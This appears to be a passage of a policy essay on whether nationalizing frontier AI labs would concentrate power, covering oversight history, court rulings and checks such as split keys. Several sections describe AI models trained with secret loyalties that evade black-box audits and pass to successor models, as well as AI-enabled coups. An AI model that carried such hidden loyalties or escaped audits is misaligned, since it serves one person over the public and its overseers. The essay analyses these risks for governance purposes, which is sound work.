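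By the 1970s, critics said the committee listened only to the nuclear industry, and Common Cause, a campaign group, called it a "huckster" for nuclear power. In 1977 the U.S. Congress abolished it and gave its functions to other committees.

Congress later gave its two intelligence committees the right to be kept "fully and currently informed". But in 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". The right to information matters less if a committee lacks the staff or determination to use it. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling also stopped committees from vetoing executive decisions, though Congress can still require an agency to notify a committee and wait before acting. Congress could require an AI project to do that before each large training run.

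### What companies already hide

Supporters of a merger can fairly reply that private labs are secretive too. Companies withhold results, redact reports and choose their own evaluators, and no general law gives the public a right to see their files. American physicists withheld papers on nuclear fission before the government asked them to. The civilian scientists who ran early wartime research strictly limited information sharing, partly to win the military's trust.

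Public bodies answer to legislatures, government auditors, inspectors general and freedom of information laws. These can provide access to more information than outsiders can get from a private lab. Anthropic could refuse to give Liam Byrne's House of Commons committee the full METR report, whereas the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy would have had a legal right to such a document. Clinton ordered agencies to give the radiation committee any relevant files, including those still secret. The committee eventually transferred more than a million pages to the National Archives.

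That investigation came nearly half a century after the commission hid the plutonium document. It also depended on a journalist, because the injections became a national issue in 1993 when a newspaper was about to publish its findings. Freedom of information laws help much less while material is still classified, and accelerating AI research may leave only months to act.

The reply works best for a merged project that keeps most of its work unclassified. A secret project would give some elected officials more information than they have now, but fewer people could tell them if the project had misinterpreted that information.

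### What a merger law could keep

Congress could write several checks into the law that created the project:

- **A committee with a right to the raw logs.** Its members would rotate, and it would have no duty to promote AI.
- **Independent auditors and a second research team.** They would hold clearances, work outside the project's chain of command and repeat its most important analyses.
- **A protected route for staff.** Anyone with a clearance could take evidence to the committee, and an outside panel could review the reasons for withdrawing that person's clearance.
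- **A court that can see secrets.** Judges would examine classified evidence themselves, and the government would give up its policy-judgement defence for harm the project caused.
- **A public measure of research speed.** The project would publish one figure, calculated by a method fixed in advance, and officials could not classify it.
- **Complete records with a release date.** The radiation committee found that agencies had often not kept the records needed to explain secret programmes later. *Openness in Government*, the administration's response, describes a 1995 order to declassify most older historical records automatically, but the order left out restricted data. A law for AI would need to avoid a similar exception.

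Other checks could not survive classification:

- **Journalists with lawful inside sources.** They could still report on the project's budget and management, but staff could not legally show them classified results.
- **Independent researchers who can repeat the work.** They would have neither the secret models nor the data.
- **Former staff who can speak freely.** Clearance rules would continue to bind them after they left.
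- **Investors who can judge the research.** Even if a partner company kept its shareholders, it could not tell them about classified results.
- **Rivals who can contradict the project.** A law could pay for a second lab, but Forethought warns that a government can reverse checks of its own design more easily than it can undo real competition.

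## How much power would the merged body hold?

A government that pays for a second lab to check its first one can also close the second lab. Officials who saw AI research accelerating could use that knowledge to get ahead of rivals, though supporters of a merger mostly assume they would use it to decide whether to stop.

Suppose research inside a merged body is running at ten times its old pace. Its managers order every other lab in the country to halt, citing the danger, but secretly continue their own research. After six months, they have made progress that would once have taken five years, while the other labs have made none. The order would have looked like caution to outsiders. The managers could do this because they had both the earliest evidence of the acceleration and the authority to act on it, which is what supporters want a merger to provide.

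### What changes when there is only one project

In their Forethought essay on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe three ways centralizing AI development would concentrate power.

The project would have no Western rivals. It would get the resources now divided among several labs, and it would no longer have to persuade customers that its models serve them better than a competitor's. Competition gives companies some reason to show that their models aren't biased towards the people who built them, and the project would lose that reason.

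The public would also get less access to advanced AI. Competing companies try to sell better models sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project could keep its best model for itself without losing customers, so courts, newspapers and opposition parties might have to use much weaker AI than the government. Hadshar and Davidson have in mind future systems that could greatly increase what people can do, so lacking access to them would be a far greater disadvantage than missing the latest chatbot.

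The third change is closer ties to the executive. The US government will probably work closely with frontier labs however many there are, but a president can't supervise six companies as closely as one project. A single project and the executive would become less independent of each other, and the project could draw on the government's other resources.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power. They call the essay a rough research note and are more confident that the overall effect is very unclear. They would change their minds if, for example, only a single project could be made secure, regulation couldn't restrain a race between Western labs, or someone designed a project that reliably shared its AI and guarded against a coup.

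Their guess also depends on how likely they think AI is to escape control. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose a merger cut that chance by a tenth but added two percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and the two outcomes were equally bad. For someone who put the chance of an AI disaster at 10%, the merger would lower that risk by one point, less than the two points of dictatorship risk it added. Someone who put it at 50% should want the merger, because it would lower the risk by five points. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that centralizing would reduce the AI risk much, partly because they expect China to speed up in response.

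### Soldiers who refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, examines the worst case. People who seize power have always needed other people's help. Soldiers have to occupy the buildings, officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers voted against the decree within hours. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, commanders who refused orders probably prevented something much worse.

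AI could remove the need for that cooperation. If AI systems flew the drones, guarded the networks and did the work of ministries, a leader could replace the people who might have refused. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. AI systems might be openly loyal to the head of an institution, even when obeying that person broke the law. They might have secret loyalties. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that was exceptionally good at hacking, designing weapons or planning a takeover.

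Someone with access to a model's training could plant a secret loyalty by teaching the model to serve one person's interests while behaving normally towards everyone else. If that model then helped to train its successor, it could pass the loyalty on. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a sophisticated version that needs no trigger phrase, because the model looks for ways to help that person in whatever job it has. The paper reports that more than 60% of US federal employees use AI every day, so one compromised model could reach most of the government.

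Aligning the model with its operators wouldn't help if the operators were planning a coup. The emergency stops Hastings-Woodhouse designed for a central project are mainly for models that misbehave, but a model helping its owner seize power might be doing what its owner trained it to do.

Outsiders would have trouble finding such a loyalty by questioning the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that such tests rarely detected loyalties researchers planted, but that monitoring the training data worked well. In a merged body, the people guarding the training data might report to the person who wanted to corrupt it.

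If there are several labs, a ministry can use one company's model to check the work of another's, and a plotter would have to corrupt both models. If every model came from one project, the model doing the checking might have the same hidden loyalty to the plotter as the model being checked. Fewer people outside the project would also have the expertise to detect that loyalty.

A merger reduces the number of people in a position to try to seize power. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of three private labs has a leader with a 1% chance of trying, and that rivals and the state would stop nine attempts in ten. The total risk of a successful seizure is about 0.3%. A single project has one such leader, so it is safer only if outsiders would stop more than seven attempts in ten. If they would stop only half, the risk rises to 0.5%. It would be higher still if the head of the project were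 more likely to try than the head of a private lab, which is probably the case because a job with that much power would attract people who want power.

Keeping labs private doesn't prevent a government from using their models for a coup. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid companies to keep records of how agencies use their models, and the Department of War already runs copies of Claude that Anthropic can't monitor or switch off. Forethought suggests training government models to obey the law as well as their users, logging their use, and automatically reporting suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. A private lab could refuse to remove such training, at the risk of losing the contract to a competitor, but a state-owned lab couldn't refuse its owner unless its staff resisted.

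### Distrust of whoever is in charge

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected to Bernie Sanders's bill in June 2026 and warned against "Central Government AI". Ma (2026) reports that Sacks warned about federal stakes in the top AI companies while Trump hinted that he liked the idea.

The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* warns that the designers of a government model would have to decide which sources to trust and which values to include, and that their answers might change with the party in power. It cites Trump's second term as evidence of how much influence a president can have across the government. Private labs make the same choices, but someone who dislikes one company's model can use another.

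Critics of the present administration also expect it to abuse a stake in the labs. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), mocks the idea that OpenAI's proposed 5% gift would be a public dividend. He thinks it is better described as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that Trump's earlier equity deals helped set a precedent that Sanders now wants to use. Once the state owns shares, the remaining dispute is over who uses the power and for what purpose.

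Conservatives worry about what Sanders would do with the labs, and Trump's critics have the same worry about him. A merged body would outlast any one president, so its supporters have to be willing to let the candidate they trust least control it.

Sacks seems to have been less worried about a government that only stops things. He later defended the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic as a last resort. His two positions are consistent, because the order withdrew a product and left Anthropic's owners in charge.

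### The power that executives already have

People who favour public control reply that the power already exists, and that nobody voted for those who hold it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) observes that the same company trains a model, owns the machines it runs on and can rewrite the rules for using it without asking anyone. The article recommends that civil society build a more decentralized alternative, not that governments nationalize the labs, but advocates of nationalization start from the same description.

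Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that if the first AGI led very quickly to superintelligence, the group that built it might become powerful enough to govern the world in practice unless others stepped in. This could happen even if the group had not planned it. If the group were a company, its AI would probably answer to the chief executive or to the board and shareholders. Nobody designed corporate governance to control political power, and nobody has tested whether it can. A chief executive could outwit the board, make a deal with the largest shareholders, or ignore both once the AI was strong enough. Even if the board stayed in control, the shareholders would be a small fraction of the people the company governed.

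OpenAI's board couldn't make its dismissal of Sam Altman stick even in 2023, when the company's AI was far weaker.

The labs' founders once distrusted other companies for similar reasons. According to Schneier and Sanders, OpenAI and then Anthropic presented themselves as the people who could be trusted to develop AI for everyone, then gave in to the same market incentives as the companies they had criticized. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, adds that the companies are already embedding themselves in the security state. If he is right, corporate and military power would remain joined even without a merger, through contracts that the public can't see and owners it can't remove.

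A government faces elections, a legislature controls its money, and courts can rule against it, as a federal judge did when the Department of War blacklisted Anthropic. Wilkins and Tucker think critics of public stakes overlook these civic benefits. Some of the anger at unelected executives comes from Trump's own supporters. Fortune (2026) reports that the War Room programme of his former strategist Steve Bannon has attacked AI companies for putting "civilization-altering power" in the hands of a few technologists. Even OpenAI, which reports early signs of recursive self-improvement, says democracies can correct course through representative government.

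Forethought expects a government would step in anyway if a private lab came close to such power. Officials would then set up a public project in haste and without allies. Supporters of a planned merger can argue that it would at least have rules.

These arguments are strong against leaving the labs to govern themselves but weaker for a merger, because Forethought argues in the same paper that a private company is the least likely of the possible builders to become a world government. The company's own government starts with far more physical force, can monitor the company and can take it over. No stronger domestic institution can check a government-led project in this way. Forethought would therefore like several democracies to share control, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

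Voters also offer only partial protection. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by the armed forces or a strongman. In the countries most likely to join a shared AI project, the figure was 31%. Elections are also years apart, and a lab working at ten times its old pace could make 40 years of progress in one four-year presidential term.

### Commissioners a president can dismiss

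Congress used to protect regulators' independence by giving them fixed terms and letting a president dismiss them early only for a reason such as neglect of duty. Sanders's bill relies on the same protection for its commissioners.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission. Trump had dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 because their service didn't fit his priorities. The Court ruled 6–3 that a president may remove officials who exercise executive power at will, reasoning that they answer to the president and the president answers to the people. Supporters of a merger value this accountability to voters, but it is also the legal reason a president could dismiss the people meant to restrain the merged body.

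The Court treats enforcing laws against private parties as executive power, so ordering a lab to stop would almost certainly count. A commission that only voted the public's shares might have a better claim to independence, because the Court declined to say exactly where executive power ends.

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let a governor of the Federal Reserve, Lisa Cook, keep her job while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court relied on the central bank's distinct history. A new AI commission wouldn't have that history, so it might not get similar treatment. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the 5–4 decision as narrow, because it concerned Cook's chance to answer the accusations against her.

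Congress still has other tools. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of an agency's members to be present, demand more than a simple majority, or rely on the Senate's power to reject nominees. The Service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act.

That is less of a drawback if a training run needs the agency's permission. Suppose a commission has seven members, four from the president's party, and five must approve any run above a certain size. If the president dismisses the other three, only four members remain, too few to approve a run. The run would have to wait until the Senate confirmed replacements.

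The president might tell the project to start training anyway. In a state-owned lab, that order would go to employees whom the president's appointees could dismiss, and it isn't clear who could sue to stop it. A private lab that began an unlicensed run would itself be breaking the law. It could be penalized under a later president, and its competitors would have strong reason to complain.

### Separating those who halt from those who run

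An AI law could avoid the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest by giving one agency ownership of the lab and another the power to halt it. The second agency would own no shares and get no credit for new models.

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, gives a reason for this split based on competition rather than runaway AI. It argues that regulators with billions of dollars invested in today's leading labs would want to protect that money, and would pass heavy rules in the name of safety that shut out new competitors. NetChoice has its own members' interests to protect, but the incentive it describes is real. An agency without a stake would have less reason to be lenient with the state's lab or to hold back its competitors.

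After *Slaughter*, however, the president could dismiss the heads of both agencies. A president who wanted to continue a run could replace whoever ordered the halt, and the split would then be only nominal. The split would be more secure if one of the two jobs lay outside the executive branch. Congressional committees can't fill that role, because the Constitution doesn't let them veto individual executive decisions. Keeping the lab private is a simpler way to place one job outside the executive branch, since the president can't appoint a private lab's managers or dismiss them for objecting.

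### Competitors who sell the same model

A central project could train the models and let many companies adapt and sell them. Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to limit any dominant lab's lead, and these would also suit a central project. The project could be required to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best one, or to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's "effective" computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

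The rule would limit the project's lead over others but not eliminate it. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, buyers would be about a year behind. If a feedback loop made it grow tenfold in a month, they would be only a month behind, but the gap in ability might matter just as much.

The sellers would give many people access to AI, but every seller would depend on the central project as its only supplier. The project could delay the next model, charge more to a seller that serves a critical newspaper, or cut off access altogether. A private lab has to sell its models to survive against competitors, while a central project would sell them only as long as the policy lasted.

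Weights that a company has already bought are harder to take away. If the project stopped selling new ones, buyers could keep using the old models and perhaps improve them, so sharing weights limits the project's power. But it also makes a later halt to AI development harder, because officials would have many more places to inspect and thieves would have more targets.

### Keys held by several governments

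William MacAskill's plan for an international project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founding countries, if that proves technically feasible. According to Forethought, two-thirds of the founders (six countries) would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, so any four could prevent it.

Cryptographers have known how to divide a secret like this since Adi Shamir published a method in 1979. It relies on two points being enough to draw a straight line, while one point leaves every slope possible. To require six people, the method hides the secret, a number, in a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. Each founder would hold one point, and five founders who pooled theirs would learn nothing about the secret.

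So the United States couldn't simply pass a law to read the stored weights. But the project has to decrypt a model to use it, and MacAskill would put half of the data centres in the United States. If the US government sent in troops after the founders had unlocked a model for normal work, it might capture a working copy that no longer needed anyone's key. Secure chips could make this harder, and MacAskill's plan also includes kill switches in case of such a seizure.

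The keys also do not prevent the training of a replacement model. If the American government left the treaty and still had enough chips, staff who had built one model could build another for it.

His treaty would be temporary, and the founders would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The advantage of an end date over most safeguards is that the body would need others' consent to carry on. But by the time of those talks, the body could have up to five years' experience of running AGI, and its members might find it very hard to refuse. A review before AGI would take place while other countries could still walk away.

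Forethought warns that a government would probably design any such project during a crisis, using whatever plan already existed. It wants someone to prepare a plan now that spreads power among several parties, requires outside audits, and includes an expiry date. That would help, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough. Audits and voting rules work only while someone outside the project can enforce them.

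### Stopping a model and choosing what it does

Much of this danger comes from combining the power to halt AI with the power to direct it. Someone who directs a lab chooses what its models learn, whom they obey and who may use them. Planting a secret loyalty in the models or turning them on political opponents requires that kind of control, which an official who can only halt training runs doesn't have. Acting alone, that official can at most keep AI as it is for a while, with the existing models still spread among several owners.

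An abusive halt is also easier to notice, because the lab knows it has received an order, has a reason to object and can go to court. If the director of a merged body quietly changed a model's training, people outside the body might not know.

Officials with the power to halt labs could still use it to direct them. An official could stop one lab and spare a friendlier competitor, or offer to lift a halt in return for favours. Something like this happened on a small scale in June, when Anthropic made commitments to the government before Fable 5 returned. Those commitments were reasonable after a security problem, but another official might have asked for shares, or for a model whose answers favoured the president.

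A law could make such bargains harder. It could set the same trigger for a halt at every lab above a given size, require officials to give a judge their reasons, and limit the conditions for restarting to those that address the danger officials had named. The halt would expire unless officials justified it again. Officials and their inspectors could read the experiment logs but would have no right to use the models or pass them to other agencies. The government's own projects would also have to stop, under inspectors the projects didn't control. Otherwise, officials could halt everyone else and continue their own work in secret.

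This narrower power has drawbacks. A mistaken halt could delay useful medicines along with dangerous models. Officials couldn't order a lab's researchers to spend the pause on safety, and they couldn't make foreign labs stop. Anyone who considers those two powers essential will want more than a power to halt, but separate laws or treaties could provide them without giving one body control of the models.

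A merger would be most open to abuse if it put every frontier lab under one president. That would remove the rivals best able to notice misuse, and since *Slaughter*, Congress has had fewer ways to protect insiders who object. A project shared by several democracies would be safer, provided the others could stop the strongest member. If a state instead held half of every lab's shares, the labs would keep separate models and competing staff, but one owner would influence them all.

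Private labs that a public authority can halt look safer than any of these, because no single person would both run the AI and decide whether it must stop. If the only alternative to a merger were private labs that nobody could halt, the choice would be much closer, because their executives could also see acceleration first and exploit it.
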